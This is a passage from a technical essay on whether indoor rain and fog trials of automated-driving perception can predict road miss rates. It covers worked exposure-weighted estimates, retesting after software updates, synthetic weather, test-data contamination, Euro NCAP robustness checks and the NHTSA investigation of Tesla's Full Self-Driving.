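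When Xia and colleagues compared artificial rain with natural rain, the lidar's readings on Paths II and III were near or below the bottom of the natural range, while on Paths I and V it recorded too many points on the dummy. The same rain setting can therefore make detection harder or easier than it is in natural rain, depending on where in the lane the test takes place. The comparison covered only the signal, so even a perfect match would not show that a learned detector misses obstacles equally often in both kinds of rain.

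Wang and colleagues compared how detectors performed in real fog and in fog that software had added to clear recordings. They trained the detectors on clear recordings from Beijing and scored them out of 100 for locating cars. The camera detector scored 7.9 in real fog but between 22.7 and 30.6 with three of the fog programs. With a fourth program, it scored 38.8 for every type of disturbance, so that program probably left the camera images unchanged. The lidar detector scored higher in real fog (37.6) than in artificial fog (24.4).

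The real and artificial fog also appeared in different street scenes. The lidar detector scored 54 in real light snow but no more than about 34 under any artificial condition, which suggests that the real recordings contained easier scenes. A test hall uses real droplets, so its errors may not resemble those of the software. Still, the results are a reason not to apply one correction to all sensors.

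### A worked estimate

The next table applies the formula to the invented trial.

| Condition | Exposure weight | Miss rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| Light rain | 8% | 1% | 0.08 points |
| Heavy rain | 1.8% | 10% | 0.18 points |
| Dense fog | 0.2% | 60% | 0.12 points |
| Total | 100% | | 0.47% |

The car misses about one obstacle in 213. If it encounters one every 1,000 kilometres, it will miss one about every 213,000 kilometres. Heavy rain and dense fog account for 2 per cent of encounters but nearly two thirds of the misses.

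To find out how far the estimate could be wrong, testers can change one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Estimated road miss rate |
|---|---|
| Dense fog is twice as common | 0.59% |
| The road miss rate in heavy rain is half the trial's | 0.38% |
| The road miss rate in heavy rain is twice the trial's | 0.65% |
| An untested condition has a weight of 1 per cent, and the car always misses | 1.47% |
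| The miss rate in clear weather is 1 per cent | 1.28% |

The untested condition has the largest effect because it can add as much as one percentage point. If a trial leaves out snow or spray, adding a few runs in those conditions may therefore help more than adding many in heavy rain.

Clear weather comes next. Even 299 clear-weather runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 1 per cent. If testers divide 1,000 runs equally among the four conditions, they will probably see no miss in the 250 clear runs, and the estimated road failure rate will be about 0.38 per cent. A single miss in those runs would raise it to 0.74 per cent. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that importance weighting can be unstable in small samples, as this example shows. The overall estimate is most precise when about two thirds of the runs are in clear weather. Testers can make these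 runs on an ordinary track instead of in a hall.

In this trial of 1,000 runs, a miss in clear weather also adds 450 times as much to R as a miss in dense fog. If the testers have lost the weather record for a run with a miss, they should calculate R for each possible condition and publish the highest value. When it is unclear which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly calculates the confidence in the software for each possibility and keeps the lowest.

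Errors in the weights and in the miss rates also combine. With standard errors σ_w and σ_m, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the variance of one condition's contribution as

w²σ_m² + m²σ_w² + σ_w²σ_m².

For heavy rain, 100 independent runs with 10 misses give a σ_m of 3 percentage points. If σ_w is 0.5 points, heavy rain's contribution of 0.18 points has a standard error of about 0.075 points, and uncertainty in the weight adds nearly as much to that error as uncertainty in the miss rate. Zhao and colleagues then add the variances as if all the weights were independent. The weights can't be exactly independent because they must add up to 1, so a larger weight for rain leaves less for other conditions.

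A low overall miss rate may also hide a high rate for one group of people. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and people with light skin far less often, but it still meets the limit on average when the two groups are equal in size. Testers should therefore publish the miss rates for children, adults and other groups alongside the overall rate.

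### What testers can still claim when a requirement fails

If the weights are uncertain, testers can still calculate an upper bound on R. Suppose they know only that clear weather makes up at least 85 per cent of encounters, heavy rain at most 5 per cent and dense fog at most 0.5 per cent. The worst mix is then 85 per cent clear weather, 9.5 per cent light rain, 5 per cent heavy rain and 0.5 per cent dense fog. With the miss rates in the example, R is at most 0.98 per cent. For an untested condition, testers can calculate the bound by assuming that the car misses every obstacle.

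Two cars can be ranked without weights if one has the lower miss rate in every condition. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose a second car misses 20 per cent of obstacles in dense fog and 0.2 per cent in clear weather, but otherwise matches the car in the example. Its total miss rate is 0.48 per cent, against 0.47 per cent for the first car, even though its miss rate in a dense fog trial would be a third of the first car's. If dense fog were twice as common, the second car would have the lower total, at 0.52 per cent against 0.59 per cent.

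A ranking may also fail to transfer when the hall affects the two systems differently. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the lidar detector scored almost five times as high as the camera detector in real fog, but the camera detector scored higher with two of the three programs that changed the camera images. Rankings are more reliable for cars with similar sensors, because errors in the artificial weather are more likely to affect both cars in the same way.

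Sometimes only the direction of an effect transfers. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports that limited tests with a real vehicle confirmed the deterioration expected from simulation. This is evidence that a condition makes detection worse, but it does not establish by how much.

Developers can use a trial to choose the visibility below which a system should switch itself off, without knowing how common fog is. On the invented curve, the miss rate falls to 2 per cent at a visibility of 70 metres, so a developer who accepts no higher rate should have the system switch off below 70 metres. The developer can raise this threshold to allow for differences between the hall and the road. If road fog might impair the car as much as hall fog a third denser, the threshold should rise by a third, to 93 metres.

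In the worked example, dense fog accounts for only 0.2 per cent of encounters but a quarter of the misses. A self-driving car can avoid those misses by staying off the road in dense fog. If a driver-assistance system switches off in dense fog, the driver still has to handle those encounters.

Even when neither the weights nor the miss rates transfer to the road, a miss in the hall proves that this car and software can fail under those conditions. The Mercedes that ADAC tested started to brake but still hit a dummy, so the developers have a fault to investigate, however rare it may be. The failure matters on the road if similar conditions can occur there.

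### The objection that trials are too artificial

A trial with a dummy and a row of nozzles in an empty hall differs from a wet street in many ways, but a list of those differences doesn't show how much any of them matters. The list alone therefore doesn't establish that the trial can't inform a road rate, as a critic might argue. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers find it safer to list threats to a result than to state the assumptions under which it would transfer. Researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption explicitly.

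In the worked example, suppose testers know the clear-weather miss rate but assume nothing about how the miss rates in artificial rain and fog relate to those on the road. The true rates in rain and fog could then be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so R lies between 0.09 and about 10 per cent, and the critic is right that the trial has contributed nothing. But if each of the other three miss rates is wrong by at most a factor of five, R lies between 0.17 and 1.6 per cent. That range is still wide, but it rules out a car that misses one obstacle in 20.

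The dispute is therefore about how large the error can be, which testers can investigate by comparing artificial rain with natural rain and dummies with people. The objection is strongest for software-limited misses. Physics limits how differently fog of the same density can weaken light in a hall and on a road, but it doesn't limit how differently a learned detector may respond to a dummy and a person. Even a factor of five could therefore be too small for software-limited misses.

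## Applying results to a retrained or different learned system

A carmaker can update the software in its cars overnight, but an indoor trial takes weeks to plan and run, so many of the cars may already have a later version by the time testers publish a miss rate. How much of the result still applies depends on how many misses were signal-limited and how many were software-limited.

Signal-limited misses, in which the sensor data contain too little information to detect the dummy, set a minimum miss rate for any later version that uses the same sensors. Software-limited misses depend on the training data, network design and confidence threshold. An update can change all three, and it can also make the system miss a dummy it previously detected.

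### Separating the two kinds of miss

A miss is software-limited if a second detector finds the dummy in time on the same recording. In Fadl and colleagues' recordings, for example, YOLO11 missed the dummy at 40 metres in 100 mm/h rain, but DETR found it with a confidence score of 0.87. Testers also need to run the second detector on recordings without a dummy, because a detector that reports a person in every image would make every miss look software-limited.

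A detector sometimes misses an object only because of its score threshold. At the same distance in rain of 80 mm/h, YOLO11 gave the dummy a score of 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.50, so its score in the heavier rain may have been only slightly too low. Testers should therefore store every candidate object with its score, including those the detector drops. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover objects that a fixed detector misses, and how many false detections this adds. A developer who adopted such thresholds would change the miss rate without retraining the network.

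Suppose a car misses the dummy in 12 of 60 foggy runs. On the recordings, at least one of three other detectors finds the dummy in time in 5 of the 12, and a person looking at the images finds it in 2 more. So at least 7 of the misses were software-limited, and at most 5 were signal-limited. Those 5 are about 8 per cent of the runs, but with so few runs the true share of signal-limited misses could be as high as 18 per cent.

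The count of five is a maximum because the detectors may miss the same obstacle through a shared weakness rather than a lost signal, especially if they learned from the same images. Fadl and colleagues used versions of YOLO11 and DETR that had both been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A stricter check is to train another detector on foggy recordings from the hall and test it on runs excluded from training. Image-quality scores can't replace this check. Panwar and colleagues tried two standard scores, PSNR and SSIM, which measure how closely a processed image resembles the clear original, and found that neither predicted how well a detector would perform.

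Part of the signal may also be lost inside the sensor. A lidar typically discards very weak echoes before it outputs its points, and a camera's exposure control may leave a dark coat completely black. An update to the sensor's software can change both, so even when the recordings appear to contain too little signal to detect an obstacle, the miss may not be permanent.

### Replaying the recordings through a new version

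If testers kept the raw sensor data, they can test a new version on the old runs without filling the hall with fog again:

1. Replay the old version first and check that it reproduces its original detections. If it doesn't, the recordings lack something that the software used in the car, such as the exact timing of each sensor.
2. Replay the new version on every run from the beginning, including the runs without a target. A tracker or a network with a memory of earlier images needs the whole approach.
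3. Compare the versions run by run. Record which one missed the dummy, the distance of first lasting detection, any false detections and the moment at which each version would have braked.
4. Repeat on the track every run whose outcome changed, and every run in which the new version would have braked or steered at a different moment.
5. Repeat a random sample of the other runs too, in case the replay failed to reveal a change.

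The track runs are necessary because the recorded images do not change with the new version's decisions. Suppose the old version braked 25 metres from the dummy and the new one would brake at 30. Braking earlier would tip the car's nose down and change the camera's view, so the recording is not a fair test of the last 30 metres. For an end-to-end driving system, testers can compare the planned speeds and paths in the same way, up to the point where the two versions would first have driven differently.

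Testers should repeat every run whose result changed between versions, whether from detection to miss or from miss to detection. If they repeat only the runs that the new version failed, and clear it when it succeeds the second time, they give it a second chance that the old version never had. The fog in the repeated run will also differ from the original. If the car's computer can run the old version in the background while the new one drives, both receive the same data until the dummy is detected or missed, and testers can tell whether the software or the fog caused the change.

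### When the average stays the same but different runs fail

In an invented example, testers replay 200 recorded runs, half in heavy rain and half in dense fog, through the old and new versions of the system.

| Outcome | Heavy rain | Dense fog | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions detect the dummy | 87 | 80 | 167 |
| Only the old version misses it | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Only the new version misses it | 10 | 3 | 13 |
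| Both versions miss it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Each version missed the dummy in 20 of the 200 runs, so the miss rate was 10 per cent before and after the update. But the outcome changed in 26 runs. Misses fell from 17 to 8 in fog and rose from 3 to 12 in rain.

Chance is a poor explanation for either change. If the update had made no difference in rain, each of the 11 changed runs would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur in only about 1 per cent of trials. For the 12 to 3 split in fog, the figure is about 4 per cent.

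The new version would do worse on the road. The earlier estimate gave exposure weights of 1.8 per cent for heavy rain and 0.2 per cent for dense fog. With these weights, the old version's misses in the two conditions add 0.09 percentage points to the road miss rate. The new version's misses add 0.23 points, more than two and a half times as much, because drivers encounter far more obstacles in heavy rain than in dense fog.

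The new version does better in fog overall, but testers should also look at the recordings of its three new misses there before they accept that result. If all three involve a child dummy, for instance, the update may have improved detection of adults but worsened detection of children.

If a replay of 200 runs shows no new misses, the arithmetic used earlier implies that new misses could still occur in up to 1.5 per cent of similar runs, and in more if the runs are not independent. The recordings also contain only the weather and dummies of the old trial, so replaying them can't reveal a fault that appears only in other conditions.

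### Predicting the effect of a changed sensor

If the carmaker fits a different lidar, the old recordings no longer match what the software will receive. Weihmayr and colleagues developed a model in 2024 to reduce the retesting this requires. It predicts the greatest distance at which a radar or lidar can detect a pedestrian in a given rainfall intensity or visibility.

The model's inputs include each sensor's transmitted power, wavelength and weakest detectable echo, plus the antenna gain for radar or the beam width for lidar. They also include the target's size and reflectivity. The model calculates the echo's strength at different distances, allowing for losses in rain or fog, and returns the greatest distance at which the sensor can still detect the echo.

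Weihmayr and colleagues then fitted the calculation to their measurements in CARISSMA's hall by multiplying the calculated losses by correction factors. These factors are meant to represent secondary effects such as drops on the sensor and a wet target. For the lidar in fog, the factor was 0.199, which reduced the calculated loss to about a fifth of its original value.

The factor of 0.199 may correct an error in the formula rather than describe the fog. With a loss of γ decibels per kilometre and a distance of R metres, the published range formula leaves a fraction 10^(−γR/1000) of the power. The usual formula would be 10^(−γR/5000), because a loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power and the light covers the distance twice. If the researchers calculated with the published formula, they overstated the loss in decibels fivefold, and the factor almost cancels that error. Using the factor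 with the usual formula would then greatly underestimate the effect of fog. The paper also gives two values for the lidar's rain factor, 1.063 and 1.163, so its factors need checking before reuse.

A more basic weakness of the validation is that Weihmayr and colleagues adjusted the model and checked it with the same measurements, so it is unsurprising that the adjusted model fit them better than the unadjusted one. They tested one radar and one lidar with one stationary dummy, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and fog with visibilities of 6 and 20 metres. Most of the eight positions were 6 metres apart, so the measured detection range was uncertain by about 6 metres. They did not test a second radar or lidar, although the model's purpose is to predict how other sensors perform.

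Even an accurate prediction would cover only the signal, and a learned detector may need more points on the dummy than the model requires. A detector trained on data from the old lidar may perform worse with a better lidar if the new points form an unfamiliar pattern. Drops also collect differently on another sensor's cover, so a correction for secondary effects may not transfer.

Physical calculations are still useful for deciding what to test. The lidar formula used earlier predicts that doubling the laser's power increases the detection range for a dummy from 100 to 141 metres in clear air, but only from about 13 to 15 metres in fog with a visibility of 20 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres, so a tester would not expect the extra power to be enough in that fog. To validate such a model, testers should write down its prediction for the new sensor first, then measure the signal at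 a few distances above and below the predicted range.

### Adding weather to images by computer

Developers can also test a new version by adding artificial weather to images taken in clear conditions. This is much cheaper than testing in a hall, and every version gets exactly the same fog.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, increase the severity of a condition until the detector first fails. They start with a clear image and add fog in steps of 2.5 per cent of the program's maximum strength. At each step, they compare the detected object with the one the detector found in the clear image. The first failure coefficient is the first strength at which the object's type changes or its position no longer matches, and they average it over 100 images. They also test rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness.

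| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average of all seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% | 62.1% | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% | 40.4% | 12.5% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, withstood more artificial weather than the other detectors in all seven conditions. YOLOv11s and its predecessor YOLOv5s had almost the same average, but YOLOv11s did better in fog and worse in snow. With 100 images, differences of 2 to 4 points may be due to chance. Both detectors processed the same images, so an image-by-image comparison could have settled this, but the paper reports only averages and their spread.

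Pettersen and Zhu also tested a racing team's detector for track cones before and after retraining with artificial bad weather. Its average rose from 83.9 to 89.6 per cent. In snow, however, the original detector reached 72.4 per cent and the best of three retrained versions reached only 69.7 per cent. As in the invented example, the average alone would not have shown that retraining did not help in one condition and may have done harm.

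The coefficients are not safe limits. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70 per cent fog, but that is the average strength at which it first failed, so it had already failed on about half the images by then. If the failure points are normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 18 points, it would have failed on 5 per cent of images by 40 per cent fog. The researchers have not calibrated the program's scale against visibility or rainfall intensity, so nobody knows what visibility 40 per cent represents.

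The method also treats the detector's result in the clear image as correct, so a pedestrian missed in clear air never counts as a failure. Some changes came from the weather program. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step and then partly recovered as the snow became heavier, which a gradual snowfall would not cause.

An earlier project, *Worsening Perception* (Fursa, Fandi and colleagues, 2021), tried to solve the calibration problem by matching detection scores instead of appearance. The researchers sprayed water on the camera of an autonomous racing car and measured how well its detector found cones. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 0.79 with a dry lens to 0.59 with heavy droplets. The researchers then added artificial droplets to clear images and adjusted their strength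 until the score fell by the same amount.

This approach is useful for testing the planner, which receives only a list of objects. But the researchers matched only the average score, so the artificial droplets may hide different cones than real droplets do. They also matched it for only one detector. A retrained version might perform well with artificial droplets and badly with real ones, and the researchers would have to repeat the matching with real water to find out.

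### Whether artificial weather predicts results in real weather

Xia and colleagues reduce the problem to whether testers can measure the gap between artificial and real conditions, and whether that gap changes the conclusion of the test. An early comparison answered neither question. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues, 2021) found that a camera detector's score out of 100 fell by 8.5 points in artificial rain on one dataset and was 6.6 points lower in real rain than in daytime scenes on another. The losses are similar, but the datasets contained different streets and the rain may have differed in intensity. Artificial fog more than halved the score, and the researchers had no real fog to compare it with.

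In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of listing objects. They checked whether the models that scored well under artificial disturbances also scored well on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that one predicted the other perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

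| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that artificial disturbances are a reliable proxy for real ones, but note that fog and brightness are exceptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to argue that researchers do not need to collect real images of bad conditions. The fog results are evidence against this, because scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog (0.349 squared), and even artificial frost predicted real-fog scores better. The high overall correlation may largely mean that strong models do better in most conditions. A high correlation also supports only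 a ranking, because two models can keep their order while both miss far more in real fog than in artificial fog.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, examined retraining by adding fog to clear street images with a physical model that accounts for the distance of each part of the scene. Detectors trained on the foggy images did better in artificial fog than a detector trained on clear images, but slightly worse in real fog. In real fog, the clear-trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.065, compared with 0.063 after training on one density of fog and 0.059 after training on several. The large gain that Panwar and colleagues found after retraining in simulated fog may therefore not carry over to real fog.

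Training on more realistic-looking fog does not necessarily produce a better detector. In a blind comparison, 22 people judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older program's in 93 per cent of choices. The researchers then gave both programs the same distance estimates, trained detectors on the resulting fog, and trained them further on real fog. The detectors scored 0.279 with the older program's fog and 0.272 at best with the more realistic fog, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a study of crowd-counting software, matches its artificial rain and snow to real images on selected visual features, but acknowledges that this does not check whether rankings transfer to real weather.

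Detectors seem to need real recordings in training to improve in real bad weather. After training on several hundred images of real fog, Mohamed and Huang's detector scored about 0.26, although part of the gain must come from learning the new camera and streets. *WILD SAM* (2026) combines real and simulated bad weather in training and reports that its lidar detector improved on real bad-weather recordings. Developers can therefore use simulated weather to find faults cheaply, but they need to test with real droplets, in a hall or on the road, to show that an update has fixed those faults.

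More elaborate simulators need the same proof. The robotaxi company Waymo announced a new simulator in a February 2026 post. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, labels that post a "capability announcement, not independent validation".

### When the trial leaks into the training data

A learned system's training data may include the test hall, its recordings and the standard dummy, which makes the trial easier for that system. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Fadl and colleagues published their recordings for others to use, and all the pedestrian images show the same model of dummy in the same hall. A developer looking for foggy images might train on them and later send a car to that hall for a test. Developers may also receive the recordings of their own car's misses and retrain on them, after which replaying those runs proves very little.

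The split between training and test images can cause a similar problem. Successive images in a fog recording are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets. Mohamed and Huang avoided this by keeping all real fog images of the same scene in one set. For recordings from a hall, testers should keep all images from the same filling of fog in one set and, if possible, take the test images from a different hall.

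To detect contamination, testers need dummies, clothes and backgrounds that the developer has never had access to. They test the system with the standard dummy and a held-out one in the same fog, before and after the update. In this invented example, each figure comes from 200 runs.

| Version | Miss rate, standard dummy | Miss rate, held-out dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 22% |
| New | 5% | 21% |

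The two dummies were about equally difficult for the old version, but the new version misses the standard dummy far less often and has hardly improved with the held-out one. If the runs are independent, chance would produce such a large difference between the two improvements in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. The new version has probably learned something specific to the standard dummy, so the 5 per cent figure for that dummy should not be applied to people.

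Changing the scene can reveal other shortcuts. Testers can cover the back wall, move the dummy away from its usual marks or leave its usual place empty. If the detector still reports a person at the empty mark, it has learned to associate that part of the hall with a person. A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits ten versions and keeps the one with the best result, that version may have scored best by chance on those particular dummies. Testers should report only pass or fail to the developer and replace part of the set after each use.

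### What to reuse and what to retest

Exposure weights describe the roads, so testers can reuse them after an update if the operating conditions stay the same. A road estimate requires that miss rates in the hall and on the road agree, and testers must check this again because it may not hold for the new detector.

A different vehicle can turn a successful run into a miss even with identical sensors and software. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 instead of 6 metres per second squared must detect the dummy from at least 26 metres away instead of 23. If testers recorded the distance at which lasting detection began, they can recount the misses without new runs. When several things change at once, they need to follow every applicable row of the checklist.

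| Change | May be reused | Must be retested |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | Sensor recordings and stored scores of all candidate objects | Misses and false detections, recounted from the scores; track runs where braking would change |
| Retrained or different network, same sensors | Sensor recordings, weather records and the list of misses that no detector avoided | All recordings by replay, including those without a target; changed runs on the track; the comparison of dummies with people |
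| Sensor's own software, such as exposure control | Trial plan and weather maps | Signal from the target in clear air and fog; detection on new recordings |
| New sensor model | Trial plan and weather maps; physical predictions for choosing distances | Signal from the target, detection, false alarms and braking |
| New sensor position, cover or cleaning system | Calculated losses in the air | Runs with wet and dirty sensors; detection from the new position |
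| Different vehicle, same sensors and software | Detection distances, if the sensors' height, angle and windscreen match | Delay and braking distance; water and spray on the sensors; a sample of complete runs |
| Trial recordings or dummies used in training | Weather records and trial plan | Detection with held-out dummies, clothes and scenes |
| Entirely different driving system | Trial plan, weather maps and checks of the dummy's physical properties | The whole trial |

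## Checking the estimate against road data

In the worked example, the trial results and the exposure weights gave an estimated road miss rate of 0.47 per cent. Testers can check this kind of estimate by driving on real roads, but only if they commit to it beforehand and can find the obstacles that the car missed.

### Writing down the prediction first

The prediction should name the software version, the roads and the period. It should define an encounter and a miss, and give the expected number of each for every kind of weather. Before the driving starts, a copy should go to someone outside the project, so that the testers can't later redefine the boundary between light and dense fog to suit the result.

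Suppose 100 cars each drive 20,000 kilometres in a year and encounter an obstacle every 1,000 kilometres. The table applies the weights and miss rates from the worked example to their 2,000 encounters. The last column shows an invented result.

| Condition | Expected encounters | Predicted misses | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1,800 | 1.8 | 7 |
| Light rain | 160 | 1.6 | 1 |
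| Heavy rain | 36 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Dense fog | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9.4 | 10 |

The total fits the prediction well, since chance alone would give 4 to 16 misses in 95 per cent of such years. But the prediction for clear weather was wrong. If the miss rate there were 0.1 per cent, seven or more misses would occur in only about one year in 400. The results in rain and fog are compatible with the trial's miss rates, although all three are lower than predicted. If the testers had compared only the totals, they would have concluded that their estimate was right.

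The number of encounters is a separate check on the exposure weights. If the fleet had met 15 obstacles in dense fog instead of 4, the fog weight would be wrong even if the miss rate was right.

If an update arrives midyear, testers can end the comparison on that date or keep the old version running in the background.

### Finding out what was really there

The test car's own object list can't serve as the reference, because it omits any obstacle the car missed. One remedy is to work backwards through the recording. If the camera clearly shows a parked car from 8 metres, that car was also there about a second earlier, when the test car was 23 metres away at 50 km/h and needed to detect it. This works less well for a pedestrian who walks off before the test car gets close.

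Some cars in the fleet can also carry reference sensors, which the driving software does not use. These sensors miss obstacles too, and in fog they may miss the same ones as the car. Suppose there are 50 real obstacles, of which the car misses 10, the reference sensors miss 10, and both miss 6. The reference sensors find 40 obstacles, and the car misses 4 of those. The testers would measure a miss rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent.

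At an average of 50 km/h, the fleet's 2 million kilometres produce 40,000 hours of recordings, too many for people to check in full. Only about 80 of those hours would be in dense fog, so reviewers could watch them all. For clear weather, they can search the recordings for signs of trouble, such as hard braking by the driver or an object that first appears at close range, and watch a random sample of the rest to estimate how many misses the search overlooks.

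With driver assistance, the driver often brakes before the car has to. If the driver slows down 40 metres from a pedestrian, nobody knows whether the car would have detected the pedestrian by 23 metres. Testers should count such encounters separately, because counting them as successes would make the car look best in fog, where careful drivers brake early.

The weather record must also be independent of the system under test. A few cars can carry visibility meters, and roadside weather stations can supplement them. For low sun, testers can calculate the angle of the light from the time and the car's position and heading, but they also need to know whether clouds covered the sun.

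### How little dense fog a fleet meets

On average, the 100 cars would have four encounters in dense fog in a year, but they could easily have only one or as many as eight. One miss in four encounters is compatible with any miss rate from about 1 to 81 per cent, so this result hardly tests the trial's figure of 60 per cent.

To measure a rate near 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, testers need about 92 independent encounters. This fleet has four a year, so it would take 23 years. A fleet of 2,300 cars could collect that many in one year, but several encounters may happen in the same fog on the same morning, so they would not be independent. If encounters came in groups of four with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, testers would need about 175 encounters.

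Sending the cars to foggy places is more efficient. In a valley where 2 per cent of encounters happen in dense fog, the same 100 cars would have 40 dense-fog encounters a year. Choosing foggy places does not bias the comparison for dense fog, provided the testers keep the exposure weights of the roads they want to make a claim about.

Testers can also compare detection distances instead of counting misses. With the standard deviation of 2.5 metres assumed earlier, 20 encounters would give the average detection distance to within about 1.2 metres. The margin would be wider on the road because real obstacles vary more than one dummy. But a fleet could collect 20 encounters in half a year in the foggy valley, and an average several metres shorter than in the hall would be a clear warning that the hall results may not transfer.

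### What Euro NCAP verifies on the track

A carmaker has far more road data than any outside tester, and Euro NCAP relies on this data in its 2026 ratings. According to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, about 80 per cent of the points in the tests for frontal collisions and lane departure come from standard scenarios, 10 per cent from harder speeds and impact positions, and 10 per cent from the robustness layers. The current rules for frontal collisions are in version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's protocol, dated July 2026.

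The table shows how Euro NCAP checks each group of layers.

| Added variation | Manufacturer's evidence | Check on the track |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers or controls the speed instead of a robot | Information on when a driver's input overrides the system | Yes |
| Small changes in the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | Simulation or the manufacturer's own claim | Yes |
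| Darkness, headlamp glare, roadside clutter, a partly hidden target | Field data | Only if Euro NCAP asks for one |
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture, low sun, and targets of another type or appearance | Field data | No |

For the first two groups, manufacturers predict how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP picks one layer at random for each scenario. If the car does worse in a track test than the manufacturer predicted, it fails that layer. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has earned at least half of that scenario's standard points.

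Euro NCAP's Technical Bulletin CA 003 specifies how manufacturers must describe their field datasets, their methods and the range of conditions covered. Some loss of performance is acceptable, but the function should stay available and working.

The layer covers how well the car performs in darkness, but for rain and fog it covers whether the function is available, which is a weaker requirement than detection. If assessors looked only at availability, they could give credit to a system that stays on in dense fog but misses most pedestrians, and none to one that switches itself off, as the Subaru did in ADAC's April trial.

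Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and that Euro NCAP is not fully independent where it relies on manufacturers' evidence. They call this reliance a transitional measure and plan to reduce it over time. The next major revision of the protocols is due in 2029.

### Field data and independent checks

The case for field data is strong. It includes real drifting fog and real pedestrians with umbrellas, so it doesn't depend on nozzles and dummies being good substitutes. A large fleet also encounters combinations of conditions that nobody would think to arrange in a test hall. An outside laboratory can't produce this evidence because it has neither the cars nor the recordings.

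The weakness of this check is that the manufacturer chooses which recordings to count. Suppose its cars met 200 pedestrians in fog and missed 20, a rate of 10 per cent. If its analysts exclude 15 recordings because the lens was dirty, and 12 of those were misses, the rate falls to about 4 per cent. Lenses also get dirty when customers drive in fog, so the lower rate can be misleading even if the exclusion seemed reasonable to the analysts.

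ADAC belongs to the Euro NCAP system but also criticizes this gap, and one of Palao's co-authors works there. ADAC reportedly ran its April trial to check manufacturers' data. The failures in dense fog are a good reason to keep checking, but they do not prove that any of the data were false, because a manufacturer may have claimed only that its system worked in lighter fog.

Independent checks need not cover every condition. If one in five of a manufacturer's claims about weather were wrong, an outside laboratory that tested five claims at random would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Testing ten would raise the chance to 89 per cent. These figures assume that the hall test always exposes a wrong claim. When a car fails, the manufacturer may object that the artificial fog was unrealistic. It could support that objection with recordings of its car detecting real pedestrians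 in natural fog of the same measured visibility.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Regulators usually learn about failures in bad weather from crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver must supervise it. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles to examine how the system performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

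On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (Reuters via KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). By then the case covered nine crashes and 3,203,754 vehicles, and investigators planned to examine six more incidents (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

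In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it had also narrowed to a failure of the system that should detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

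Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. NHTSA does not describe those three as preventable, and the count is a poor measure of the update's benefit. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with the update affecting anywhere from 7 to 70 per cent of them.

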